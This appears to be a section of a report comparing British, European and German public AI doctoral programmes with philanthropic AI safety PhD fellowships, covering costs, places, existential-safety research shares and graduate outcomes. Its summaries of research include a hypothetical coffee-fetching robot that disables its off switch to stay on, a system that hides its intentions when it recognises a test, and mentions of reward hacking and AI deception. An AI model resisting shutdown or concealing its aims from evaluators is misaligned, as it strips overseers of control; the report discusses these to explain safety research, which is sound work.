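
Several networks have worked on subjects close to those of the British centres. Safer Autonomous Systems, led by KU Leuven in Belgium, dealt with the safety of machines that act without constant human control, a subject close to York's interests. NL4XAI, led from Santiago de Compostela in Spain, looked for ways to have AI systems explain themselves in ordinary language, which is nearer to the work on trust at King's and Imperial.

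A third network, AlignAI, is about aligning language models with human values. Its title is the closest of the three to the vocabulary of people who worry about advanced AI, but the word "align" doesn't show that a project is about catastrophic risk. A developer can also fail to align a model in ordinary ways, for instance if a tutoring program gives worse explanations to pupils who write badly.

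The Netherlands and Ireland have national programmes that spread doctoral candidates over several universities. In the Dutch ROBUST programme, whose declared subject is trustworthy AI, candidates work in laboratories that universities run with companies and other organisations. University College Cork leads Ireland's Centre for Research Training in AI, which trains people in AI generally. ROBUST is therefore closer in subject to relAI, and the Irish centre is closer to ELIZA.

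### Where the topics come from

The similarities between these programmes partly reflect European policy. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI that set out seven requirements. The right-hand column below gives an invented example of a doctoral topic for each requirement.

| Requirement | What it asks for | A possible topic |
|---|---|---|
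| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions and step in when necessary | Why doctors stop checking a tool's advice |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system is accurate, withstands attacks and has a plan for when something goes wrong | Proving that a small change to a picture can't change a classifier's answer |
| Privacy and data governance | Developers protect personal data and check its quality | Training a model on hospital records without exposing patients |
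| Transparency | People can trace and understand decisions, and know when they are dealing with AI | Explaining a refused loan in ordinary language |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system avoids unfair bias and works for different people | Testing whether a tool gives worse advice about older patients |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | The system benefits society and limits its damage to the environment | Training a model with less electricity |
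| Accountability | Somebody answers for the system, and people can seek redress | Deciding who compensates an injured patient |

All four of relAI's themes fit into this list. Safety and security come under technical robustness, privacy has its own requirement, and responsibility covers parts of most of the others. This overlap doesn't prove that the Munich team worked from the guidelines, since a computer scientist could have arrived at the same themes independently. The link to national policy is clearer. According to DAAD, the Zuse Schools are part of Germany's AI strategy, which aims to develop AI with a focus on trustworthiness, ethical standards and European values.

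The EU's AI Act of 2024 turned several of these ideas into legal duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their developers have to manage risks, check their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The systems must also be suitably accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks.

The Act gives companies a reason to hire people who understand these subjects and to offer problems to doctoral students, though it doesn't set professors' research topics. It also helps consortia write their bids. According to CORDIS, doctoral networks should respond to well-identified needs, and a consortium can easily show a need by citing a law that thousands of companies must follow.

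The seven requirements are a poor guide to priorities, however, because the experts didn't rank them by how much harm a failure could cause. One network could study the energy use of language models and another could study whether an AI system would resist being switched off, and both could claim to work on trustworthy AI. The second topic could affect far more people if the worst fears about AI are right, but a consortium has no particular reason to choose it. UKRI's priority area in responsible and trustworthy AI had the same weakness.

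### Where loss of control appears

Loss of control does appear in European policy. The AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which could pose what it calls systemic risks. Its introductory text mentions weapons of mass destruction, models that copy themselves, and problems of control that arise when a model doesn't do what people intend. A code of practice drafted by independent experts in 2025 includes loss of control among the risks that developers of these models should assess.

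These concerns are much harder to find in the doctoral programmes. None of relAI's themes is specifically about them. The school's annual symposium in November 2025 was about generative AI. Speakers discussed communication networks, medical imaging, decision-making systems, governance and certification, according to TUM's *relAI Symposium 2025*. The school also introduced a new research area there, on how reliable AI can improve teaching through tutoring systems and digital learning assistants.

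A student could study loss of control within the existing themes. "No harm or danger" covers extinction, and a model that leaks information or resists instructions also raises questions about security. But the student would have difficulty finding two supervisors for the topic among the 33 fellows, whom the school brought together to work on medicine, robotics and decision-making.

An EU network could focus entirely on loss of control, since the Commission lets consortia choose their subject. The organisers would need willing employers in at least three countries and evidence that such researchers are needed, for which they could cite the AI Act. Finding enough supervisors might be harder, but they could look in several countries, while a British centre has to find 20 to 40 in one or a few universities.

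## How large are the public programmes beside philanthropic fellowships?

The public programmes are much larger. York plans to take 12 students a year, while the Future of Life Institute's Vitalik Buterin PhD fellowship has averaged about four. York is also one of 12 British centres from the 2023 round. But the gap is much smaller among students whose research fits the institute's definition of existential safety.

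Three other philanthropic schemes belong in the comparison. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, chose a class of PhD fellows every year from 2018 to 2022, and it still funds some individual PhDs through the scheme described in its *Career development and transition funding*. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity, supports students who work on conflict and co-operation among AI systems and people.

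| Programme | Places a year | Total students | Money per student | Length | Who may apply | Does the money follow the student? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King's and Imperial | About 12 | About 65 planned | About £100,000 from UKRI (2019 average) | 4 years | Mostly computer scientists; at most 30% international | No |
| York (SAINTS) | 12 | 60 planned | About £163,000 from UKRI (2023 average) | 4 years | Graduates in several disciplines; limited international places | No |
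| All 12 British centres of 2023 | At least 120 | At least 600 | Up to £195,000 from UKRI | 4 years | Depends on the centre; limited international places | No |
| relAI, Munich | About 10 | About 50 by summer 2026, if it filled every post | A public-sector salary | 3 years | Graduates from any country | No |
| One full EU network | 15, once | 15 | €279,360 before family allowances | 3 years | Anyone who has not recently lived mainly in the employer's country | No |
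| Buterin fellowship | About 4 | 15 in the classes of 2022 to 2025 | $210,000 plus tuition and fees | 5 years | New PhD students, and existing ones who lack money for this research | Yes |
| Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship (closed) | About 8 | 41 in the classes of 2018 to 2022 | About $217,000 on average | Up to 5 years | Current and incoming PhD students in AI | Yes |
| Cooperative AI fellowship | About 15 | 30 in the classes of 2025 and 2026 | Research budgets; in 2026, up to $120,000 more for a few | Up to 3 years | Current and future PhD students at any accredited university | Yes |
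| Coefficient Giving's career grants | No fixed number | Unknown | Depends on the applicant's budget | Varies | People from any country who want to reduce global catastrophic risks | Yes |

Most of the public totals are planned numbers, while the fellowship totals count people the funders have named. The intake figure for King's and Imperial comes from a notice by Meroño Peñuela advertising 12 funded places for September 2022, which fits a plan for about 65 students over five years.

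### Counting the fellows

The Future of Life Institute lists eight Buterin fellows in the class of 2022, three in 2023, and two each in 2024 and 2025. Applications for another round closed on 21 November 2025, so the total may have risen slightly since. The institute won't take applications in autumn 2026 because it is pausing to reassess the programme, and it has given no date for starting again. It has also paused its other PhD fellowship, on AI governance in the United States and China, which offers the same funding.

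Buterin fellows must agree to give half their gross pay to charity if they join certain AI companies within two years of finishing, even on a safety team. The institute thinks that anyone who works for a company racing to build AI as capable as humans, or more so, does humanity net harm unless the company pushes for strong, binding regulation. Its examples of such companies are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. This unusual condition could put off some students who would otherwise be a good fit.

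Open Philanthropy's fellowship was larger. The figures in the table below come from Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018), Open Philanthropy (2019), Open Philanthropy (2020) and Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022). Good Ventures is a foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants. For 2021, the table uses Good Ventures' figures of $1.3 million for five fellows, because Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) gives about $1 million for four fellows but names five.

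| Class | Fellows | Total over five years | Average per fellow | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | $1,135,000 | $162,000 | Over 180 |
| 2019 | 8 | $2,325,000 | $291,000 | Over 175 |
| 2020 | 10 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 | Over 380 |
| 2021 | 5 | $1,300,000 | $260,000 | 397 |
| 2022 | 11 | $1,840,000 | $167,000 | Not given |
| All | 41 | $8,900,000 | $217,000 | |

All five classes of the Open Philanthropy fellowship together cost less than one average British doctoral training centre of 2023. Based on the number of applicants alone, the fellowship could have been larger, since Open Philanthropy chose about one in 80 in 2021.

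The 2022 average per fellow is probably too low. Five of that year's 11 fellows were also Buterin fellows, and the two funders split the cost of those five equally. If the $1.84 million is only Open Philanthropy's share, it covered the equivalent of 8.5 fellowships, at about $216,000 each. Both funders include the five joint fellows in their totals, so the two schemes have supported 51 people, not 56.

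The Cooperative AI Foundation has about as many fellows a year as York has students, but most of the fellows get far less money than the students. *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* lists 16 fellows from 177 applications, and *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* lists 14 from 240. All 14 get budgets for conferences, computing and wellbeing. Only the "Scholars", who ranked in the top 1% of applicants and so would be two or three people, also get money to live on.

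Even the Scholars may not get the full $40,000 a year from the foundation, because it only tops up the funding a student already has. A student with a $25,000 stipend would receive $15,000.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's PhD fellowship was more generous at first. For the 2025 class, the foundation offered up to $40,000 a year plus any tuition costs, and would renew the funding for the whole PhD. The current round is open until 20 December 2026, and the foundation's *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship* promises budgets and a community of researchers but does not mention a stipend. A student therefore usually needs another source of money, which may be public. Annie Ulichney, one of the 2026 fellows, already has a fellowship from the US government's National Science Foundation.

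The career grants are the hardest to count because Coefficient Giving sets no minimum or maximum number of them, and the same scheme pays for master's degrees, internships and months of private study. Cecil Abungu, for example, got a grant in late 2021 for a PhD in law and AI at Cambridge. The scheme may have funded many other PhDs, in which case the philanthropic totals here are too low.

### What does a place cost?

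In 2023, UKRI awarded £117 million to 12 centres, an average of £9.75 million each. That is £195,000 per student for a centre with 50 students, the expected minimum, or £162,500 per student with 60, York's target. The average seems a reasonable guide to individual awards. According to Northumbria University's *Record funding boost enhances Northumbria’s global reputation for AI research and teaching* (2023), the university's centre gets up to £9 million, or £180,000 per student with 50 students.

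The 2019 round came to £201 million, or £201,000 for each of its 1,000 students. UKRI provided £100 million, and industry contributed another £78 million and universities £23 million, according to Times Higher Education. UKRI's share alone was £100,000 per student, which makes the round look cheaper. The full figure may be too high for the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, at King's and Imperial. Industry money averages nearly £4.9 million per centre, and this centre reports only "£1m+", although the two figures may not count the same things.

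Partners contributed £110 million to the 2023 round, some of it in kind, or about £183,000 for each of 600 students. Including this raises the total to £378,000 per student.

Spending per student also depends on which students are counted. If SUSTAIN, the farming centre, got an average award, UKRI is spending about £244,000 for each of the 40 students it was due to fund, or £163,000 for each of the 60 planned.

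A centre's grant also pays for fees, research costs, courses and staff, so none of these figures is comparable with a fellow's $40,000 stipend. A fairer comparison would use a Buterin fellow who studies at a British university, pays the standard British fee and finishes in four years. The table below assumes that a pound is worth $1.30 and treats the fellowship's $10,000 research fund as a single payment. For York's research costs, it uses the £2,500 a year that the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI expected to give its students in 2024.

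| Cost over four years | York student | Buterin fellow in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | £87,220 | £123,077 |
| Fees | £20,952 | £20,952 |
| Research costs | £10,000 | £7,692 |
| Courses, events, staff and inflation | £44,328 | £0 |
| Total | £162,500 | £151,721 |

The York figure for courses, events, staff and inflation is what remains of £162,500 after subtracting the other three figures. It would be smaller if York's stipends rose quickly, and larger if partners paid for some of the students.

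The two places therefore cost about the same. The fellow gets about £36,000 more to live on, while the York student gets courses, a cohort and someone to organise them. For some students, the difference in stipends has disappeared. According to the University of York's *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, the centre offers £31,000 a year to those who qualify for home fees, because it belongs to the government's TechExpert pilot. That is slightly more than the fellow's $40,000 at $1.30 to the pound.

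Funding a fellow at an American university would usually cost much more, because tuition there can be tens of thousands of dollars a year. PhDs there also tend to take longer, which is why the fellowships last up to five years.

Open Philanthropy's average of $217,000 looks low by that standard. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021) lists the terms as $40,000 a year to live on, $10,000 a year for travel, equipment and other research costs, and all tuition and fees. Over five years, this comes to $250,000 before tuition and fees. The average is probably lower because many fellows were already partway through their PhDs. Adam Gleave, for example, was in his fifth year when he joined the 2022 class.

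Neither kind of figure covers the full cost of a doctorate. British universities pay for their academics' time and for buildings, while American universities recover some of these costs through the tuition that fellowships pay. The EU's €279,360 covers three years of employment, so it isn't directly comparable with either.

### How many places are about existential risk?

The Buterin fellowship accepts only research that could help people understand or greatly reduce existential risk from AI. It is unclear how many students at a public centre would meet that test.

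The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI has published short descriptions of research by 12 students, none of whose projects came up earlier. A project counts here if it applies to AI fairly generally, not just to one use, and deals with a type of problem that the institute gives as an example, such as interpreting or verifying systems that learn, or preventing them from pursuing dangerous objectives. The student doesn't have to mention extinction.

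Four of the 12 pass:

- Nathalie Kirch works on mechanistic interpretability, which means finding out how a network produces its output from its internal workings, and on the robustness of language models.
- Israel Mason-Williams also uses mechanistic interpretability, to understand neural networks in general.
- Omar Adalat combines reinforcement learning with formal methods, including shielding.
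- Basak Kocaoglu studies reward hacking, in which a system finds a loophole in its objective, and is building a logical framework to describe how it happens.

Two more are borderline. Akchunya Chanchal wants to make neural networks learn concepts instead of superficial patterns, and to prove limits on what the networks do. Christos Ziakas lists AI safety among his interests, but his PhD is about making generative models better at handling unfamiliar situations. This could make them safer or just more capable, and the institute doesn't automatically count work that increases general competence.

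The other six fail because their work has no obvious connection with human extinction, though much of it is useful research on safety or trust. Rui Wang predicts crime in London, Mingrui Ye applies language models to education, and Ma'ayan Armony uses common-sense knowledge to make robots' plans safer. Lukas Twist works on AI and software engineering, Katharine Sparks combines language models with databases of facts, and Gerrit Quaremba works on AI that helps people create content. Quaremba is an aligned student, so the centre's grant doesn't pay for him anyway.

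A third of the students count under this rule. If the same share held for all 65 planned places at the King's and Imperial centre, about 22 would count. If it also held for York, the two centres' combined total would fall from 125 to about 42. York's real share may well be lower, because its students mostly study systems with a stated use.

The same test should apply to the fellowships. All 15 Buterin fellows pass, since the institute has already judged them. Open Philanthropy selected fellows more loosely, for an interest in AI's long-term, large-scale effects. Its last two classes included 11 fellows whom the institute did not also fund, and about six of them pass. One is Lauro Langosco, who studies how to make generally intelligent systems do what their operators want. Others clearly fail, such as Daniel Kunin, who studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn.

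If six in 11 is typical of the 36 fellows whom only Open Philanthropy funded, about 20 of them work on existential safety. Adding the 15 Buterin fellows brings the total to about 35. The two main British centres plan to train more than twice as many people as these two fellowships have supported, but the totals for existential safety alone are fairly close, at about 42 for the centres and 35 for the fellowships.

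### How much depends on the judge?

If we counted generously and included both borderline students, six of the 12 would qualify and the two centres' total would rise to about 62. A stricter test might require students to explain how their research would reduce existential risk, because the institute's definition depends on the purpose of the research. None of the 12 descriptions does this, so the total would be zero.

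That zero is misleading, however, because none of the profiles of Open Philanthropy's 2022 fellows mentions extinction or existential catastrophe either, and five of those fellows had money from the Future of Life Institute specifically for that subject. People don't necessarily give their reasons for doing research in a short profile. The institute reads full applications, so it can ask about purpose, while an outsider has only a list of topics.

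The sample is also small, and its 12 students all come from one centre and were not randomly selected. Even in a random sample of that size, a result of four would be compatible with a true share of about 14% to 61%, or between nine and 40 of the 65 places.

The choice of definition affects the count more than any of this. If the aim is to count the people Britain is training to make AI safe in hospitals, cars and public services, most of the excluded students belong in the total, as do many at the other centres. The Cooperative AI Foundation would use yet another definition. It generally doesn't fund work on aligning one AI system with one person, which is central to what many people mean by AI safety, because it focuses on interactions between agents with different goals.

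### Would the students have done the research anyway?

Public funders pay for many more places than philanthropies do. A York student and a fellow in Britain cost about the same, so the difference comes from governments spending more and defining the subject more broadly. The public places are also steadier at the moment. York will keep recruiting until 2028, while the Buterin fellowship has stopped taking applications after four listed classes and Open Philanthropy's ended after five.

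The places are in different countries too. Six of the 15 Buterin fellows are linked with the University of California, Berkeley, and only three with British universities (two at Cambridge and one at Oxford). The money follows the student, but it hasn't spread very widely. For students who want to study in Britain, the centres offer far more places than this fellowship.

The number of funded places doesn't measure how many extra researchers the money produced. Someone who just missed a place at York might have found an ordinary studentship and written much the same thesis, and a student at Berkeley might already have had a departmental stipend. The Future of Life Institute accepts existing PhD students only if they would otherwise lack the money to work on existential safety, whereas Open Philanthropy welcomed students who already had funding.

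Coefficient Giving may turn down good applicants who have equivalent support elsewhere, but it will consider students whose existing funding restricts their research or requires a lot of teaching. A grant to one of these students doesn't increase the number of PhD students, though it may change what the student works on, which wouldn't show up in a count of places.

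## What have the graduates done, and whom have they influenced?

Several students from the King's and Imperial centre have taken jobs in AI safety or related fields, and some have written papers on questions central to alignment. There is much less evidence that graduates of the public centres have changed standards or regulation. It is also hard to tell how much difference the centres made to their graduates, because some already wanted to work on AI risks when they applied.

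The graduates are also very new. Bath's centre, ART-AI, took its first students in 2019 and reports that it received its first theses in the 2023–24 academic year. York's first students started in 2024 and should finish in 2028, so York has no graduates yet. A survey of what all of York's students are doing five years after their PhDs will not be possible until 2037.

### Where the graduates went

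The clearest figures are in AI4BI CDT's *Alumni Destinations*, which covers the University of Edinburgh's centre in biomedical AI rather than a safety centre. The centre recruited students from 2019 to 2023. By autumn 2025, 42% of its graduates had gone into industry, 42% into academia, 11% to research organisations and 5% into healthcare. Their employers include Novartis, AstraZeneca and the NHS.

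Edinburgh gives no total, but the smallest group that fits these percentages is 19 people, split eight, eight, two and one, which would make the 5% in healthcare one person. The categories also don't show what the graduates work on. Someone in industry might be checking whether a medical tool is safe or trying to increase its sales.

Bath's director, Eamonn O'Neill, writes that graduates are pursuing successful careers in industry and academia (ART-AI). The centre has also celebrated five recent graduates by name, including Joe Goodier, who studied how a diagnostic system can detect data unlike the data it learned from (ART-AI). His subject would fit York's idea of safety well.

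The King's and Imperial centre (STAI CDT) mostly reports on individuals. It says its first graduate was Patrick Henriksen, whose thesis was about verifying, training and repairing neural networks.

Mackenzie Jorgensen, who studied fairness, became a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. STAI CDT describes her project there as part of a European programme on secure and safe AI, with a focus on human oversight and governance.

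Richard Willis was due to start a postdoctoral job in June 2025 on a project funded by the UK AI Security Institute but led by Yali Du, a supervisor from the centre. The project is one of 20 in the same grant programme. In STAI CDT's *Q&A with Richard Willis on his upcoming Postdoctoral role* (2025), he says he will study how AI assistants behave when their user's interests conflict with other people's. For instance, an assistant could book its user the earliest doctor's appointment or leave it for someone who may be more seriously ill. Willis planned to build tests that developers could use to check their own models.

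Francis Rhys Ward has moved furthest into work on the risks of advanced AI. He is research director of Arrow, a new AI safety non-profit in London, according to *Francis Rhys Ward (Rhys)* from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He has also worked at the UK AI Security Institute and at two other AI safety non-profits, Redwood Research and LawZero. MATS doesn't date these jobs, so he may have held some of them before he finished his PhD.

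These three people are less than 5% of the roughly 65 students the centre planned to train. They are not a random sample, since a centre is more likely to write about a student who joins a safety project than one who drops out or joins a bank. None of the three works at a company that develops frontier models, but three people are too few to show how common that is.

Even the number of students is uncertain. STAI CDT's *UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI Welcomes its fifth cohort* (2023) reports 20 students in that cohort, but the centre had advertised only 12 funded places for the previous year. Anyone calculating a destination rate would have to state whether it includes aligned students.

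### The absent-minded driver

A student's research can have influence even if the student later leaves the field. The best-documented example of influential research from the King's and Imperial centre is *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023), which Matt MacDermott wrote with five researchers at Oxford. The paper extended a way of drawing games to cover players who forget things.

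A multi-agent influence diagram shows what each player knows, what each can choose, and how those choices affect the outcomes each player cares about. Safety researchers have used these diagrams to define fairness formally and to analyse the incentives of systems that recommend content, as MacDermott explains in STAI CDT's *Matt MacDermott co-authors paper that wins Best Paper Award at TARK 2023* (2023). Earlier work usually assumed that players remember their past decisions and observations, which is often unrealistic. For example, a team of robots that can't communicate reliably behaves like one forgetful player.

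The paper uses a well-known puzzle about a driver on a motorway with two identical exits. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. At either exit, the driver can't remember whether they have already passed one.

If the driver decides in advance either to take every exit or to take none, the result is 0 or 1. Suppose instead that the driver leaves with probability p at each exit. The chance of passing the first and taking the second is (1 − p)p, and the chance of passing both is (1 − p)², so the average result is:

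4(1 − p)p + (1 − p)² = 1 + 2p − 3p²

This is highest when p is one third, which gives 4/3. A driver who makes a fresh random choice at each exit therefore does better than one who sticks to a fixed plan.

Forgetting is a bigger problem when there are several players. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Fox and colleagues show that there may be no such equilibrium if forgetful players randomise separately at every decision. An equilibrium always exists if each player can instead choose a complete plan at random at the start.

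They also show how a trusted mediator can help. In their example, Alice is equally likely to be hardworking or lazy, and Bob decides whether to hire her. Bob gets 10 for hiring a hardworking Alice, 0 for hiring a lazy one and 6 for hiring nobody. A lazy Alice can send the same signal as a hardworking one without lowering her payoff, so Bob learns nothing from it and never hires her, which leaves Alice with 0 and Bob with 6.

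Now the mediator picks one of two signals at random, reveals it only to a hardworking Alice, and advises Bob to hire her if her signal matches. A lazy Alice has to guess and is right half the time. Bob's average result rises to:

½ × 10 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 6 = 6.5

Alice gets 4 from the job if she is hardworking and 6 if she is lazy, so her average rises from 0 to 3.5. Both are better off because the mediator gives each player only the information they need, when they need it.

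The paper won the best paper award at TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge, in June 2023. The award is good evidence that specialists admired the work, but the paper contains theory that other safety researchers might use, not a method for making any particular AI system safer.

The paper's acknowledgements show that three students worked on it with three kinds of public funding. MacDermott had funding from the King's and Imperial centre, James Fox from Oxford's centre in Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems, and Lewis Hammond had a studentship from one of EPSRC's broad grants to universities. Only MacDermott was at a centre with "safe" in its name.

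Fox later worked with MacDermott on a measure of how strongly an AI system pursues a goal, and by then he also belonged to the London Initiative for Safe AI. A count of only the students at safety centres would miss both Fox and Hammond. Public money may therefore support more research close to alignment than the centres' titles suggest, although one paper isn't enough to tell how much more.

Prize counts, by contrast, can be too high. The King's and Imperial centre announced that MacDermott had won the award, while the University of Oxford's *Oxford Led Team win Best Paper Prize* credited an Oxford-led team. Both descriptions are fair, but adding up each university's successes to get a national total would count the paper twice.

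### Does the robot mean to stay switched on?

MacDermott and Ward also worked together at the centre. One of their papers, *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), addresses whether a system does something on purpose, a question behind many fears about advanced AI. It defines intention in a way that people can test from a system's behaviour.

Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would no longer prefer its action once an alternative was guaranteed to produce the same outcome. One of their examples is a robot that fetches coffee and resists attempts to switch it off. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose coffee is worth 10 to the robot, disabling its off switch subtracts 1, and there is a 30% chance that somebody will otherwise switch it off before it finishes. Disabling the switch gives 9, and leaving it alone gives an average of 7.

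If the robot were guaranteed to stay on, leaving the switch alone would give 10, and the robot would have no reason to disable it. So the robot disables the switch in order to stay on. Suppose disabling the switch also sets off an alarm. If the alarm were going to ring anyway, the robot would still disable the switch, choosing 9 over 7, so the alarm is only a side effect.

This robot values staying on because it can't fetch coffee when it is off, not because anyone told it to. Safety researchers call this kind of aim an instrumental goal. Ward and colleagues prove that their definition of intention matches an existing formal account of instrumental goals, so researchers can use the same diagrams to look for both.

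They also apply the definition to language models and to systems that learn by trial and error. The behavioural test is equivalent to their definition only if the system always makes the best choice for its goals, even after somebody changes its surroundings. Real systems make mistakes, and one that recognised the test might hide its intentions. The formal theory also covers only a single decision, though that decision can be the choice of an entire strategy.

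In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) ask how strongly a system's behaviour suggests that it is pursuing a goal at all. In their example, a mouse goes left or right to look for cheese, which is equally likely to be on either side. They compare how well two assumptions predict the mouse's moves: that it is trying to get the cheese with some level of skill, and that it moves at random.

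If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, its score is:

0.8 ln(0.8) + 0.2 ln(0.2) − ln(0.5) = 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because the two behaviours are equally unlikely to be accidental. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

The score depends on which goal the observer considers. The mouse that always finds the cheese goes left half the time, so it scores 0 for the goal of going left. MacDermott and colleagues can search many possible goals at once, but someone still has to choose which to include.

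Other researchers have criticised the measure. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that the measure has conceptual and technical problems, and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The paper also criticises attempts to find goals inside a model and recommends simulations that show how goal-directed behaviour emerges when many agents interact.

This criticism is a sign of influence, since researchers seldom write a paper arguing with work they consider irrelevant. But it doesn't show that anyone uses the measure to decide whether a real system is safe. Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind co-wrote both of the 2024 papers, so the students had close contact with a researcher at a frontier developer, but that doesn't mean the company has adopted their methods.

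The centre is known for logic and verification, but Ward's PhD there was about deception by AI, a subject central to the fear of losing control of AI. The centre lists him in its 2020 cohort without the "aligned student" label it gives some others, so its grant presumably paid for his place.

### Has any of this changed the rules?

Students at the King's and Imperial centre have met policymakers, but there is little evidence of what came of it. Jorgensen interned for six months at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, according to STAI CDT. Madeleine Waller hosted an event about regulating AI with Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the House of Lords committee on AI. Anna Gausen co-wrote a report for the Alan Turing Institute on the security risks of generative AI.

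Israel Mason-Williams won a place on the Talos Fellowship, which helps people start careers in European AI policy. He is an aligned student, so the centre's grant doesn't pay for him. (He was also one of the four students counted in the last section as working on existential safety, which makes that estimate slightly too generous to public funding.)

Some of the research could be useful to a regulator. Jorgensen's thesis sorts methods for reducing bias by how they use people's demographic information, a distinction that can matter under British discrimination law. For example, a bank might equalise its loan approval rates by setting a lower threshold for one group, and a court might find this discriminatory. A regulator that knew which methods worked this way could give banks clearer advice.

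An internship, an event or a relevant thesis only gives someone a chance to influence policy. Better evidence of influence would be a standard that cites a student's work, or an official who can say which part of a rule changed because of it. York's researchers have come closer to showing such influence by contributing to a draft British standard for AI in healthcare, but they were established staff, not students at the centre.

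Ana MacIntosh, director of operations at York's centre, told the University of York that she wants to support policy change on safe AI and find ways for the university's research to make a difference. She said she wasn't concerned about AI and robots running away by themselves, because people are responsible for how they develop and use them. This is one person's view, but it fits the centre, whose graduates will probably be more useful to a regulator of cars or medical devices than to one worried about human extinction.

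### Who decides what the field works on?

The students have had some influence on what other researchers discuss. Five of them, including Ward and MacDermott, organised a workshop on safe and trustworthy AI in 2022, and Ward helped organise another in 2023. These events brought people together but probably did not change the direction of AI safety.

Ward's career suggests that outside groups may also influence the centres' students. In STAI CDT's *Francis Rhys Ward*, a profile from early in his PhD, he says he had just finished a summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a non-profit research group, where he studied why AI agents might manipulate people and each other. His PhD ended up being about deception. The fellowship may therefore have helped to shape his publicly funded research, though he might have chosen the same subject anyway.

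The argument that small, targeted grants shaped the whole field is similar. Suppose only 40 PhD students in the world work on a subject. A funder that supports eight more each year adds another 40 in five years, whereas eight more a year would barely be noticeable in a field with 10,000. Some of the new students then become supervisors, review papers, run organisations and hire people, so their influence continues after the grants end.

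Open Philanthropy supported about eight fellows a year, and some publicly funded research shows traces of their influence. For example, Adam Gleave, one of the 2022 fellows, co-wrote an introduction that MacDermott and colleagues recommend for one of the techniques behind their measure. The introduction was useful to others, but Gleave joined the fellowship late in his PhD and might have written it without the money.

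Programmes also publish success stories about their own alumni. ERA runs a much shorter research fellowship on AI risk, and its *Alumni outcomes* describes Claire, a former fellow who went on to work with the United Nations and the US government and then on AI governance at Microsoft. She calls the fellowship a turning point. She may well be right, but ERA chose which alumni to feature, and fellows can't easily judge what they would have done without a fellowship they enjoyed.

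The same concentration of money could also have narrowed the field. If a handful of funders pay for most of the work, students learn which subjects those funders like and propose more of them. The people who get funded later advise applicants and help choose the next group, so it is hard for someone with a different idea of safety to get funding. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh are partly describing this narrowing when they complain that people identify AI safety too closely with existential risk.

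In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied this culture through its online forums and careers advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. They argue that these activities sustain a community with roots in concern about existential risk and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. They also argue that community-building and research reinforce each other, and that members carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

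This kind of study can explain how a community spreads its ideas, but it can't measure what a PhD fellowship adds, because it doesn't compare fellows with similar students who had no fellowship. It also doesn't establish whether the influence was good. Drawing talented people towards the problem was a success if advanced AI could cause human extinction, but if the danger is small or distant, the same grants drew them away from more urgent work.

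The complaint about narrowing seems stronger for research on advanced AI than for safety research in general. British students who want to work on medical tools, fairness or robots have far more public places than philanthropic ones, so philanthropic fellowships are very unlikely to have crowded them out. A student with an unusual theory about how people might lose control of AI has fewer options, because the public centres may have no suitable supervisor and the few interested philanthropists may prefer another approach.

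### Would they have gone there anyway?

The centre can't take all the credit when graduates such as Ward and Willis continue to work on AI safety, because it selected people who already cared about the subject. This is the main problem with judging a programme by its graduates. MATS dates Ward's work on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI as broadly capable as people) to 2019, the year before he joined the centre. Willis had been a research scientist in machine translation. In STAI CDT's *Richard Willis*, he says he wanted to spend his career reducing the risks of AI and making the most of its benefits.

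Suppose a centre trains 20 students at £100,000 each, and six later get jobs at a safety institute. The centre could report that it produced six safety researchers for about £333,000 each. But if five of the six would have done a PhD elsewhere and joined the institute anyway, the centre produced only one extra researcher, for £2 million.

Even that may be too generous, because if the institute had one vacancy and 30 good applicants, it would have hired someone else without the graduate. The gain is then the difference between the graduate and the runner-up, plus or minus the effect of whatever the runner-up did instead. If the vacancy would otherwise have stayed empty, the graduate adds a whole researcher.

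The calculation can also understate a centre's effect. Someone who was always going to work on AI safety may do it better after four years of good supervision. Ward said the main benefit of the King's and Imperial centre was its community of students and supervisors, and he wrote at least one paper with another student there. That paper might not exist if the two had studied in different places, even if both had still become safety researchers.

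Not everyone gets this benefit. Willis valued the friendships he made at the centre but described his PhD work as individual, and he wanted more collaboration in his next job. He also found his research rather far from practical use, though he appreciated the freedom to explore, which a project with a fixed purpose might not have given him.

### What data would settle it?

Centres could start by publishing what happened to every student, including those who left without a PhD. They would need to check on each cohort at the same points, perhaps one, five and ten years after the students leave. They would also need to record what people work on as well as who employs them, because "industry" is too broad a category to be useful.

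Centres should also ask applicants about their career plans before choosing between them. If 80% of those who get a place already intend to work on safety, and 80% do so afterwards, the centre may have changed little. A rise from 30% to 60% would be more promising, though some students would have become interested in AI safety over those years anyway.

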